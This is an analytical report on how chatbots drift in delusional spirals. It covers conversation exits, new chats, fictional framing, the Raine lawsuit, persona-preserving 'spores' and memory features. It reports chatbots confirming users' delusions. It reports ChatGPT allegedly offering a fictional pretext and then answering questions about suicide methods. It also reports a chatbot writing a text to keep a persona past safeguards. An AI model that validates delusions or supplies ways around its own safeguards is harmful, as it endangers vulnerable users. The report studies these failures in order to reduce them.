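Claude Opus 4.1 treated the user's worries as technical questions in 19 of its first 20 replies. At message 21, when he asked whether it was more aware than other algorithms, it recognised the problem and advised him to step away from the chatbot. It repeated that advice in each of its next eight replies and ended the conversation at message 30. That ending may have been a technical fault, because the paper doesn't state whether the researchers used Anthropic's app, where the model could end conversations, and one caption records an empty response for that day. Opus 4, which had the same ability in the app, answered all 30 messages.

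This exit came very late to limit drift, after three weeks of replies that took the user's suspicions at face value. The timing still fits Anthropic's rule that exits are a last resort. The exit was late mainly because the chatbot was slow to recognize the problem, and a looser rule on exits would not have changed the first 20 messages.

Closing the chat much sooner could also do harm. Haiku 4.5 advised the user to step away at message 3, when he had only mentioned a bad night's sleep and a worry that companies were watching him through his devices. Sterna and colleagues consider this premature, because the model had barely tried to explain or reassure. An exit at that point would have cut off a tired, anxious man for asking an ordinary question. Detecting a problem also doesn't always lead a model to advise a break. The two GPT-5.1 models settled into a clinical view of the user by messages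 21 and 24, but never suggested he take a break from them.

In the earlier example of the man with a theory of gravity, editing the message just before the exit removed the refusals and kept the praise. By contrast, if Sterna's user had edited message 30, Opus 4.1 would still have had its own nine careful replies in the conversation. A new chat would have included none of them, but his opening message would by then have been far more alarming than his original question about tracking, so the model might have recognised the danger at once. The researchers gave every model the messages in order in a single conversation, so they didn't test this and can't tell how much of the late recognition came from the growing history and how much from the increasingly explicit messages.

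### A new chat as a remedy

Some people who have studied delusional spirals recommend starting new chats. In the best-known case, Allan Brooks, a Canadian, came to believe during three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT in May 2025 that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the full transcript. In October 2025 he advised companies to encourage users to start new chats more often, because safeguards weaken in long ones.

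Brooks's recovery offers some support for this. His belief collapsed after he described the discovery to Gemini, which had none of the ChatGPT conversation in its context and told him the discovery was almost certainly false. He had changed both the model and the context, so it's unclear which change helped. Asking for a second opinion inside the old chat may not help much. When Lee asked GPT-4o, with the full history in its context, whether their findings were accurate, it told him they were.

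Opening a new chat can undo drift or get around an exit, depending on what the old conversation contained and what the user asks for next. Suppose the man with the theory of gravity opens one at turn 40, after twenty turns of praise, and asks whether the theory holds up. He gets a fresh assessment because the praise is no longer in the model's context. If he instead opens one after the exit at turn 60 and asks again for the threatening messages, the three refusals are gone from the context too, and he may get what he wanted.

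A service following Adler's advice would therefore do best to suggest a new chat early, while the old one contains more flattery than warnings. Once a model has detected a crisis and begun to respond well, there is a good case for keeping the conversation open, or at least passing the warning on. Anthropic's exit usually comes at the worst time, just after the attempts at redirection that a new chat without memory would discard.

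## Why does calling a request fiction get past redirection?

Calling a request fiction often gets it past redirection because most redirection depends on what the model infers about why someone is asking. Companies can't simply ban subjects such as suicide, violence or drugs, since nurses, students, worried parents and novelists all have good reasons to bring them up. The model therefore has to judge from context what kind of person is probably asking, and a fictional framing makes the same request look innocent.

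A model may start to treat a conversation as a crisis because the user sounds desperate and asks unusually precise questions. The user then says that all of this concerns a character. If the model accepts this, it can attribute the desperate tone to the character and the precise questions to research. It may have understood every message correctly except for the false claim that the conversation is about fiction.

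The explanation also benefits from coming last. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the latest message strongly influenced a model's character. They didn't measure how the model judged the user, but a recent explanation may similarly outweigh an hour of earlier evidence.

The text of a request, even a harmless one, may not show whether it is really for fiction. Someone might ask a chatbot for a furious resignation letter from a nurse who has spent eleven years on the same ward. If the letter is for a short story, it should be as bitter as possible. If the user is the nurse and means to send it tonight, a calmer draft or advice to wait until morning would serve her better, because she may need a reference. The ward and the eleven years don't help the model tell which it is, since novelists invent such details and real nurses leave them out. The model could ask, but a nurse who doesn't want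 advice can say it's for a story. She may even be writing a story about a nurse who resigns, because she is thinking of resigning herself.

### What a ban on dark fiction would cost

A company could avoid the problem by refusing all fiction about suicide, abuse or violence, whatever its purpose. That rule would deny help to anyone writing a suicide scene like the one in *Anna Karenina*, and to most authors of crime novels and war stories. It would also exclude people who write about a death in their own family and change the names.

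People who are really writing fiction probably far outnumber those who only say they are. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people ask for a scene about a character's despair, of whom 990 are writing fiction and 10 are describing themselves. A ban on such scenes would refuse all 990 writers. A fairly good classifier that catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the writers would still flag about 50 writers. When the people in danger are a small enough minority, most of the people a filter stops will be writers.

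A partial refusal takes much less away from writers than a full one. A chapter about despair needs the character's thoughts, what her friends failed to notice, and what happens to them afterwards. It rarely needs a method that would work in real life, so the model can write the scene and leave the method out. This applies the safe-completion approach to fiction. Its great advantage is that the model doesn't have to guess correctly whether a user is in danger, because it withholds the instructions either way and a novelist still gets nearly everything she asked for.

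Withholding practical detail from fiction means that some writers who care about technical accuracy would have to do that research elsewhere. It also doesn't address stories that do harm through their theme. A scene that presents death as peaceful and deserved could be bad for a suicidal reader even if it contains no practical detail.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The details below from the *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, are allegations, not established facts.

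According to the lawyers, Adam first told ChatGPT in December 2024 that he found the possibility of suicide calming. By 10 March 2025 he was describing his own suicidal behaviour, and ChatGPT correctly called it suicidal ideation. When he wrote that he was about to end his life, it gently suggested he reach out for help, then continued the conversation.

Around 21 March he asked ChatGPT about suicide methods. The lawyers allege that it answered, then offered to help him make the material accurate if he was asking for a piece of writing, and said it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. When he asked a more specific question, ChatGPT at first resisted and gave him crisis resources. He replied that he was working on a character, and it thanked him for clarifying and answered. The lawyers allege that by the early hours of the next day he had attempted suicide by the means it had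 described.

The complaint alleges that the fictional framing came from the chatbot, whose offer "taught Adam how to circumvent its safety protocols by claiming creative purposes". The messages it quotes show ChatGPT's offer coming before Adam's claim. The lawyers infer that he learned the idea from the offer, but a teenager could easily have thought of it alone. Either way, a chatbot that names the acceptable reason in advance makes the check almost useless, because the user then knows which answer will let the conversation continue.

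However, the fictional frame explains only a small part of what the lawyers allege. In later exchanges, including the last one, Adam told ChatGPT openly about his attempts and plans, and the lawyers allege that it still gave him technical answers. If that is true, the safeguards were failing even without a cover story, and the character was one of several ways past them.

In a court filing on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid users to bypass its protective measures. Jay Edelson,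 the family's lead lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT as OpenAI had programmed it to act.

The 100 referrals and the family's allegations could both be true. A model can give a crisis line number and answer the dangerous question in the same reply, or one message later. The number of referrals shows how often ChatGPT tried to redirect Adam, but not whether it went on to answer him anyway. His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to what caused his death, and they are also a reason ChatGPT should have been more careful with him.

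OpenAI's argument about its terms is strongest for the moment when Adam gave a false reason for his question just after receiving crisis resources. It is much weaker if ChatGPT had already suggested that reason to him. The family's claims include strict product liability for defective design, under which a manufacturer generally has to allow for misuse it could reasonably foresee. OpenAI would have trouble calling a claim about fiction unforeseeable if its own product had suggested one. The company might still win on causation. Adam did circumvent a redirection in the broad sense used here, but that doesn't make him responsible for what ChatGPT wrote next.

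The two sides also disagree about the rules OpenAI gave the model. The family's lawyers allege that OpenAI originally told ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of self-harm, but in May 2024 told it instead to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". They say that in February 2025 OpenAI also took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. Fortune (2025) reported that the family's original lawsuit alleged OpenAI's systems had detected how serious the conversations were and had not ended them.

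Keeping the conversation open may not have been the mistake, though. Anthropic's exit has an exception for people at imminent risk, who could otherwise be left alone in a crisis. An instruction to stay is defensible if the model stays to connect the person with help. According to the family, ChatGPT stayed in the conversation and kept answering.

The case is still open. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that on 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated. The cases listed in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) include one by Allan Brooks, who believed he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership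 team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### Role-play that turns sincere

If the complaint is accurate, Adam's remark about a character was a deliberate disguise, however desperate he was. Other people start with genuine fiction and gradually stop treating it as fiction. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes several such cases among 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots.

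One of these users was writing a screenplay with a chatbot and became attached to a recurring character. The user had the chatbot play that character, and developed romantic feelings after it wrote love letters. Another wrote stories about cosmology, built a new form of mysticism out of them with the chatbot's help, and eventually identified the chatbot as one of the beings in the texts. A third discussed science fiction at length and came to think that they were a character with supernatural powers and that others were watching them.

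None of these people needed to lie to the chatbot. "This is a screenplay" was true on the first day and may have been partly true months later, when the love letters had started to matter more than the script. A safeguard that looks for false claims would have found none. Asking these users whether they were serious might not have helped much either, because at some point they may not have known.

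Researchers who read such logs afterwards also have trouble telling role-play from what users really mean. Moore and colleagues had a Gemini model label each message in these logs, using the three messages before it as context. They went through many rounds of revision to help the model make this distinction, and they still advise caution about any statistics produced this way. Two of the researchers checked every message the model had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal labels but only 82 of the 133 violent ones.

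Role-play probably accounts for only some of the 51 violent labels the researchers rejected. But they had a psychiatrist on the team, the full logs, and no time pressure. A chatbot has to decide before its next reply, often with less information.

The researchers recommend that general-purpose chatbots never claim to be sentient or express romantic interest in users. They anticipate the objection that such messages have a place in fiction, and respond by citing a participant who began by generating stories and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. The case is a serious warning, but it can't show how often this happens, because the study recruited only people who had reported harm. It would not have included anyone who wrote a romance with a chatbot and came to no harm.

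A narrower rule would be fairer to writers. The model would let a character declare love inside a story, but would step out of the story when the user began to address that character as real. This might have helped the screenwriter, but it would have been less useful for the person who believed they were a character from science fiction, because someone can express that belief sincerely without leaving the story.

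### Frames that nobody chose as a disguise

A delusion can change what a request seems to mean, just as a story can. Someone who believes that hurting himself serves a spiritual purpose will sincerely give that as his reason, and a model that goes along with the belief may treat the injury as meaningful rather than as an emergency.

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, measured how much difference such a frame makes. They based 30 fictional users on 40 reported cases of delusions reinforced by chatbots. Each user had one of three kinds of belief: that the AI was sentient or godlike, that they had received a spiritual revelation, or that they shared a special emotional bond with the AI. Another model played these users in 16-turn conversations. Each user began with small talk, became mildly and then moderately distressed, and spent the last four turns expressing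 thoughts of harming themselves or others.

The researchers ran every conversation in two versions. The user was equally distressed in both but held the delusion in only one. A judge model then scored whether each reply confirmed the delusion and whether it directed the user to professional or social support, which the researchers call a safety intervention.

| Model | Replies that confirmed the delusion to some degree | Interventions when the user was delusional |
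|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Under 5% | More frequent than with distress alone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41% | More frequent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% to 61% | Less frequent |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% to 61% | In the last four turns, 11% of conversations had at least one, compared with 37% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 53% to 61% | In the last four turns, 22% of conversations had at least one, compared with 66% |

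Delusions made GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5 more likely to offer help, but made the three smaller open models less likely to, even though the user was just as distressed as in the conversations without a delusion. Haiku 4.5 was already directing users to support in 67% of delusional conversations when the first mild distress appeared.

The smaller models detected the user's distress, but when the conversation involved a delusion, they often didn't suggest help in response. When the researchers told the models to assess the distress before replying, they rated it as moderate in 88% to 99% of the final turns with a delusion and in 94% to 100% of those without one. Even OLMo and Qwen recognised it about equally well in both versions.

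Llama-3.3-70B suggested help more often to delusional users but still confirmed their delusions in 41% of its replies. A study or company that counted only referrals would have rated this behaviour as an improvement. The Raine case had a similar mix of referrals and continued engagement.

Aquilina and colleagues suggest that the problem builds up as a model accepts one premise after another. In delusional conversations, longer runs of accepted premises were associated with fewer interventions (a correlation of −0.44), whereas in conversations without delusions they were associated with slightly more (0.26). This fits the idea that each accepted premise makes the next warning harder to give. The correlation doesn't prove it, since some models may be both more likely to accept premises and less likely to intervene.

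These findings make it harder to think of framing as a trick, because a frame can change a model's response even when the user is completely sincere. Stopping users who lie would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. The model can also introduce the frame itself, as Grok did when it treated Lee's sincere messages as fiction. For the smaller models in this study, the response depended on whether the model accepted the premise, which either a dishonest or a deluded user can supply.

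The study has limits. The researchers simulated all the users, kept conversations to 16 turns, which is short compared with the real cases, and switched off the reasoning some models do before they answer. They also left out delusions of persecution. The gap between large commercial models and small open ones may narrow as newer open models appear.

### Judging a request against earlier signs of distress

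An obvious remedy is to judge a request against everything that came before it. If someone has spent an hour describing despair and then asks a dangerous question on behalf of a character, the model should give more weight to the earlier messages than to the fictional framing. OpenAI has reported safer responses when ChatGPT takes earlier warning signs into account. This approach also restricts writers less than banning such requests would, because a novelist whose conversation contains no such signs still gets the benefit of the doubt.

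In the Raine case, the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, allege that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16. With that history, a claim to be writing about a character should have changed nothing. But the lawyers also allege that ChatGPT had the full history when it answered him, and it had named his suicidal ideation eleven days before. It seems to have lacked a rule for how to act on that information.

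Aquilina and colleagues tested something close to this remedy on the four open models by having them assess the user's distress before each reply. This cut the odds of a more harmful reply by 64% with users who were distressed but not delusional. With delusional users, the reduction was only about 3%, calculated by multiplying the two effects the researchers report. The models wrote down that the user was in distress but in some cases still went along with the harmful idea.

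The models did better when instructed to first assess whether the user held delusional beliefs, then draft a recommendation for how to respond, and then write the reply. This significantly reduced how much they confirmed delusions, although they still suggested help less often than they did to users without delusions. Having the model summarise the conversation first made it less likely to suggest help, possibly because the summary repeated the delusion. A service that passes on earlier signs should therefore explain what they mean and how to respond, since a neutral account could make matters worse.

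Even the better instruction depends on the model detecting the delusion, which the weaker models did badly. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly labelled as delusional 62% of the messages that were only distressed. People also find this difficult. Two raters with clinical training read a sample of the simulated users' messages, and they agreed well with the intended level of distress (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately on whether a message was delusional (0.57).

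Earlier signs can also be missing, either because the user presented everything as fiction from the first message or because the chat is new and has no memory of previous ones. The model then has only the story as evidence, with nothing earlier for the story to outweigh.

Sometimes the signs are present but misleading. A novelist who has spent a month on a book about grief will have a long history of despairing messages, nearly all in her characters' voices. If she has also mentioned her own depression, a cautious model might treat each new chapter as a symptom. She would lose a useful tool because she was honest about her health, and other writers might learn not to mention theirs. The rule would work worst for someone like the screenwriter in the Stanford-led study, whose real feelings appeared mostly inside the fiction.

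A model should therefore use earlier signs to decide how careful to be, without treating their absence as proof that a user is safe. If the purpose remains unclear, the model can look for a reply that would be acceptable either way. For the nurse, it could write the furious letter and add a line at the end saying that if she really plans to send it, she might want to sleep on it first.

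## How do users themselves carry a persona or belief into a new chat?

Users can bring back much of an old conversation without a memory feature. Some paste in a description of the chatbot's old personality, some upload their whole chat history to a rival service, and others return with the same belief. The most detailed evidence comes from the logs of the 19 people Moore and colleagues studied, including the screenwriter who became attached to a character.

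### Spirals that ran across many chats

The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, and the longest had 5,067. Fourteen of the 19 people submitted between 50 and 984 conversations each, typically more than 300, and the other five submitted one each.

Someone with 300 chats would lose very little if an exit closed one, because the other 299 would still be open and a new one would take seconds to start. Many of the chats were also too short for the repeated refusals that must come before an exit like Anthropic's.

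These figures probably overstate how far the spirals spread. The dated logs cover between 11 months and almost three years, so they likely include many ordinary chats about work or recipes. The researchers don't report how many conversations contained delusions, but they found that romantic messages and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Three people also account for more than half of the messages.

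The researchers drew up 28 codes for what happened in the chats, such as a user treating the chatbot as a person or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A Gemini model scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well a code fitted. A score of 7 usually counted as a match, but the codes for self-harm and violence required a 9. Three people then rated each of 560 sampled messages without seeing the model's answers. The model agreed with the majority 78% of the time, but it found too many matches. The majority confirmed only 183 of its 299. These errors don't affect the number or length of the conversations, which come straight from the users' files.

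The study can't show how often these users edited a message to get past a refusal, because the researchers had to choose one branch of each conversation to analyse. ChatGPT's export files keep every branch, so an analysis of the full files could probably measure this.

### Rituals and pasted personas

Some participants deliberately carried a spiral from one chat to the next. They designed elaborate rituals and coded messages to preserve the memory of "their" chatbot and to check that it was still the same one in each session.

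One user invented a greeting so that the chatbot could prove its identity. This is a poor test because a chatbot with no record of the greeting can still play along, and a sycophantic one probably will. The exchanges became more and more ritualised, and the user came to believe that the chatbot was building a special AI system for them.

Another user, who often engaged in sexual role-play, asked the chatbot for a text that would maintain its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into several conversations, revising it between them. The chatbot claimed that the text had caused "emergent behavior". The user was circumventing the safeguards, but the chatbot supplied the means and then praised the result. The Raine family's lawyers make a similar allegation about the fictional purpose that ChatGPT offered Adam.

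A chatbot can also propose restoring a lost persona. When one user threatened to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend, the chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first. Fear that a company would erase a unique, conscious chatbot came up consistently in the logs, and the researchers think it fed delusions about AI developers. A user with that fear could take an exit as confirmation of it.

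Moore and colleagues summarise each case in a few sentences, so it's unclear how many chats the pasted text reached, how well it worked, or whether any of the transfers followed an exit.

### Lopez's account of "spores"

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the same practice in a much larger group. Lopez investigated people who believed they had "awakened" a persona in a chatbot, usually one preoccupied with spirals and its own consciousness. Many of them kept what Lopez calls spores, which are stored texts that define a particular persona well enough for it to reappear later. They shared guides to making spores, written for people without technical skills. Most kept their spores for personal use, though a few spread them widely.

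Lopez distinguishes spores from seeds, which are short texts meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chat. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced roughly the right kind of persona. Users also moved personas to other companies' models fairly often, apparently in many cases because the chatbot suggested it. The vast majority of cases started with GPT-4o, but most large models could keep a persona going.

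Lopez read hundreds or possibly thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and recorded 115 cases, some of them harmless. Lopez guessed that there were 2,000 to 10,000 cases in all but had little confidence in that figure. Lopez could see only what people chose to post and found few full transcripts, so it was usually impossible to tell how much a user had done to produce the persona.

One commenter on the essay described asking a chatbot to condense its persona into a short text, then using that text to open new chats. The same persona reportedly came back in ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Kimi and, before some updates, Claude, while models that reason before they answer tended to drop it. Around the time they started doing this, the commenter entered an altered state that lasted for months. Another reader thought it sounded like a manic episode, and the commenter largely agreed. The account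 usefully describes how someone moves a persona between companies' chatbots, but it's weak evidence that the persona was the same each time, because the person judging the likeness was unwell.

Lopez's view of memory is unclear. On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats, and some users credited this with helping their personas emerge. Lopez's essay notes that cases had already surged at the start of April, and considers a 27 March update to GPT-4o a likelier cause. Yet in a footnote Lopez blames the memory update for the frequent overlap between these personas and psychosis, and in the comments calls it significant because it let a new chat start from the conclusions of the last one. These claims could all be true if the March update started the surge and memory then helped sustain it, but Reddit posts aren't enough to separate the two effects. Users don't need memory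 to carry a persona into a new chat, though, since a spore would work even with memory switched off.

### What Lopez's critics dispute

Lopez calls most of these personas parasitic because they reinforce users' false beliefs and get users to spread them. The commenter nostalgebraist objected that this leaves out the users' reasons. People who sincerely believe that a sentient being is trapped and in danger will try to help it, which nostalgebraist considered misguided altruism. Lopez replied that a relationship can be parasitic even if the host is willing, and that the personas had also inflated their users' sense of importance. When another reader challenged the claim that most cases were clearly parasitic, Lopez agreed that it was probably overstated and edited the essay.

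This disagreement affects what a company could do. If the texts themselves keep a persona going, a service could try to detect and block them. If users' beliefs keep it going, blocking one text would only lead them to write another and give them more reason to think the company was suppressing their friend. The participant who kept revising a persona text despite the safeguards fits the second explanation better.

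Critics also questioned how much a spore transfers. One commenter compared these texts to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold while passing on very little information. On this view, the text triggers a tendency the model already has. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a reply on a personal blog, argues that similar personas could appear without any common source inside the models, because AI companies train their models on largely the same writing and users copied one another's texts. It also argues that GPT-4o's role in starting most cases is a fact about that model, which Lopez's focus on personas tends to obscure.

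If these critics are right, pasting a text into a new chat might produce a new persona of the same general type, which a hopeful user mistakes for the old one. A researcher could test this by giving several spores to one model and one spore to several models, then having people compare the results without knowing which is which. Neither Lopez nor the critics ran such a test.

### Whether the same persona returns

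An experiment with a different kind of system suggests that users could easily be mistaken. Paul was a personal agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks and can act without waiting for a message. It ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and its standing instructions included a description of Paul. In February 2026, after a series of automated check-ins, the agent told its user that Paul was somebody else.

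In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) traced the problem to the surrounding software, which included the persona text when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. The earlier conversation stayed in the context, so the model could still read everything it had written as Paul. Fraile Navarro then varied what the model could read.

| Persona text | What came before the test message | Result |
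|---|---|---|
| Present throughout | 1 to 15 automated check-ins | No failures in 20 sessions |
| Missing after the first turn | 1 to 15 automated check-ins | Failures in 37 of 40 sessions, such as treating Paul as someone else |
| Missing after the first turn | A conversation with a person, rich in details of the persona | The agent never treated Paul as someone else in 20 sessions |
| Missing, then restored | The same conversation throughout | The agent spoke as Paul again in all 5 sessions |

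In all ten sessions with only one automated check-in, that check-in caused a failure. When the user contradicted the agent, as the real user had done, it went back to chatting normally in 13 of the 37 failed sessions. But normal conversation was a poor sign that Paul had returned. In a further test, Fraile Navarro asked 18 seemingly recovered agents who they were, and only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the persona text. Fraile Navarro revised the scoring scheme for these figures after the raters disagreed, but the original scheme gave a similar result, with 0 of 18 and 15 of 17 answering as Paul.

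A companion chat differs from this setup. Fraile Navarro removed the persona text and kept the conversation, whereas a user who pastes a persona text into a new chat does almost the reverse. The pasted text is also part of the user's message, which companies train models to give less weight than the operator's instructions. Custom instructions, a setting that adds the user's own text to every chat, would be closer to Paul's arrangement. Companion chats rarely include automated check-ins but normally include long personal conversations, and one such conversation maintained Paul's persona in all 20 sessions. A user who pastes in an affectionate transcript might therefore restore more of a persona than one who pastes a short description.

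The experiment tested one model in one agent system and compressed long gaps between messages into a short time. Paul was an ordinary assistant whose identity didn't depend on a false belief. Fraile Navarro measured which name the model used for itself, but whether the model still endorses the user's beliefs matters more for drift. A restored persona could use its old name and still tell the user that he is wrong, much as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 apologised for the old replies to Lee and then disagreed with them.

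### The user's belief

Resetting a chatbot doesn't erase the user's own memory of the old conversation, even if the user pastes none of it into the new chat. The man with the theory of gravity opens a new chat already convinced of it, and he will probably say so in his first message.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long the user and the chatbot influence each other within a conversation. It uses 390,447 messages from 19 people, gathered by largely the same team, with each message labelled by whether it endorsed a delusion. In the paper's statistical model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades at a steady rate. If its half-life is *h* turns, the share left after *k* turns is 2^(−*k*/*h*), where a turn is one message from whichever side is being influenced.

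| Influence | Half-life in turns | Share left after five turns | Messages over which built-up influence persisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 | 25% | 17 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.40 | 24% | 10 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 1% | 9 |
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | Under 0.1% | 4 |

The values in the last column are much larger than the half-lives because delusional messages often follow one another closely, and each adds to the remaining effect of the earlier ones. The user's effect on the chatbot was strongest at first, about four and a half times the chatbot's effect on the user, but it disappeared almost immediately. Over whole conversations, the chatbot's effect on itself was the largest. On average, it roughly tripled the odds that the next reply would endorse a delusion.

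This is a good argument for an empty new chat, which removes the chatbot's earlier replies, the largest of the four influences. A branch from just before an exit keeps those replies. A pasted transcript falls in between, because the old replies come back as part of the user's message rather than as the model's own turns. Mehta and colleagues didn't test whether replies in that form influence the model as strongly.

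The half-lives are counted in messages, so they don't measure how much a belief fades between chats, whether overnight or during a week away. A half-life of 2.4 turns also doesn't mean that users stop believing after a few messages. The labels record what people wrote, and someone can be certain of a theory for months without mentioning it in every message. The researchers also ran no experiment, so something outside the chat, such as a sleepless week, could have affected several messages in a row.

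People's attachment to a persona can outlast the model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, it effectively ended every relationship that depended on it. Lopez saw users grieve as if a friend or lover had died, and their campaign brought the model back within days. Lopez also noticed that the phenomenon began to subside that month, with some people returning to their earlier interests, and thought the retirement was the likely reason. The cause is uncertain because GPT-4o was soon available again, though many users suspected the restored version was weaker.

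The recoveries Lopez describes usually began when something changed the user's mind, most often a lie from the chatbot that was too blatant to accept. The commenter who had moved a persona between companies used a private reminder that an AI will agree with any statement, however ridiculous. Users carry a reminder like that into every new chat, as they did the belief.

### Moving to another company's chatbot

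Companies now help people bring their old context from a competitor's chatbot. Gemini accepts either complete chat histories or a summary of what the old chatbot has stored about the user. Sanglaji's *Make the switch* (2026), written for Google, explains that the user gets this summary by pasting a suggested request into the old chatbot, then copies the answer into Gemini. Engadget's *Google Gemini now lets you import your chats and data* reported that both options were available to free and paid consumer accounts. At launch they excluded people under 18 and users in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* gives instructions for importing ChatGPT and Claude histories and warns that the process can take up to a day.

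According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, Claude saves only the key information from an import, as separate memory entries that the user can review. Claude's memory focuses on work, so it may not keep unrelated personal details. That might filter out a companion persona, but users can add such details themselves. The prompt that Anthropic suggests giving the old chatbot also asks for any instructions about tone and style, which make up a large part of most personas. In *Switch to Claude without starting over*, Anthropic promises that the "first conversation feels like your hundredth", but that continuity may be harmful for someone in a delusional spiral.

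Moving a chat history will probably get easier. The Data Transfer Initiative, which promotes moving data between services, has written a common format for chat histories. Its page *AI & Data Portability* describes the format as covering messages, context and metadata. The group's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) also describes a free tool that runs on the user's own computer and turns a full ChatGPT archive into context for agents such as OpenClaw, the software Paul ran on.

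An exit has no effect in any of these places. Anthropic can refuse new messages in a closed Claude chat, but it can't control what Google or a program on someone's laptop does with a copy. A shared format could carry a note that a company had ended the chat, but the receiving company could ignore the note, and the user could delete it first. Many people would also object to a record of a bad night following them from one company to another.

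*How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) argues that the freedom to leave a chatbot is a safety feature, because knowing that another chatbot is safer is of little use to people who would lose all their data by switching. The article recommends Selective Memory, a tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, that lets people choose which conversations to transfer and flags sensitive subjects such as health and money. A user could leave behind the conversations that made up a spiral, but someone who still believes what was said in them would probably choose to transfer them.

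Lee's history made some models more cautious and others less cautious, so whether a full import does harm depends on the model that receives it. People who switch chatbots to get a second opinion, as Allan Brooks did with Gemini, would be safer asking for it before they import the old conversation.

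## What do memory features bring back into a new chat?

When a memory feature is on, the service adds some information from earlier chats to a new one, so the user doesn't have to paste it in. This information could be a false belief, a correction, or the fact that the user's brother is ill. It is much shorter than the original conversation, so its effect on drift depends heavily on what the service keeps.

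### From an old chat to a new context

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, divide the memory process into three steps. An extraction step turns a conversation into short snippets of text, which the service stores. When the user opens a new chat, a retrieval step looks for snippets that seem relevant. A formatting step then places them in the context, for example as a bulleted list.

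Leaked instructions cited in *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggest that chatbots usually add a fixed set of memories to the context at the start of every conversation, instead of searching for relevant snippets. These memories often sit among the operator's instructions, which carry more weight than a user's messages. A belief stored as a memory might therefore influence the model more than the same belief in a pasted transcript, though Pulipaka and colleagues didn't compare the two.

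For the man with the theory of gravity, a memory feature might reduce 18,000 words to one line recording that he is developing a new theory and likes direct feedback. That line would omit the model's praise, the refusals, and any indication that the theory is wrong.

Extraction can also lose the context of a statement. In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, Grush (2026) describes making pretend investments with a chatbot after telling it they were just for fun. Almost six months later, when Grush asked about real investments, the chatbot brought up one of the pretend stocks as a real holding and reported how much it had gained. Role-play could come back as fact in the same way, which would be worse for someone like the screenwriter who fell in love with a character.

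### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini compared

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini differ in what they store and in how easily a user can remove it. The main documents are OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. The comparison below is approximate and describes the services in late 2026.

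| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can draw on | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps | Topics saved during chats and, on paid plans, searches of past chats | Past chats and information the user has asked it to save |
| Off switch | One for the whole account, and for some users separate ones for saved memories and chat history | Pause, which keeps the entries unused, or reset, which deletes them; also a switch for a single chat | One for saved information and another, Keep Activity, for storing chats |
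| Unrecorded chats | Temporary chats never add to memory but can read it if the user allows | Incognito chats neither read memory nor add to it | Temporary chats stay out of personalisation |
| How long the company keeps unrecorded chats | Up to 30 days | 30 days by default | Up to 72 hours |
| What outlasts a deleted chat | Any separate saved memory made from it | Any memory entry made from it | Reportedly nothing from the chat itself, after a short delay |

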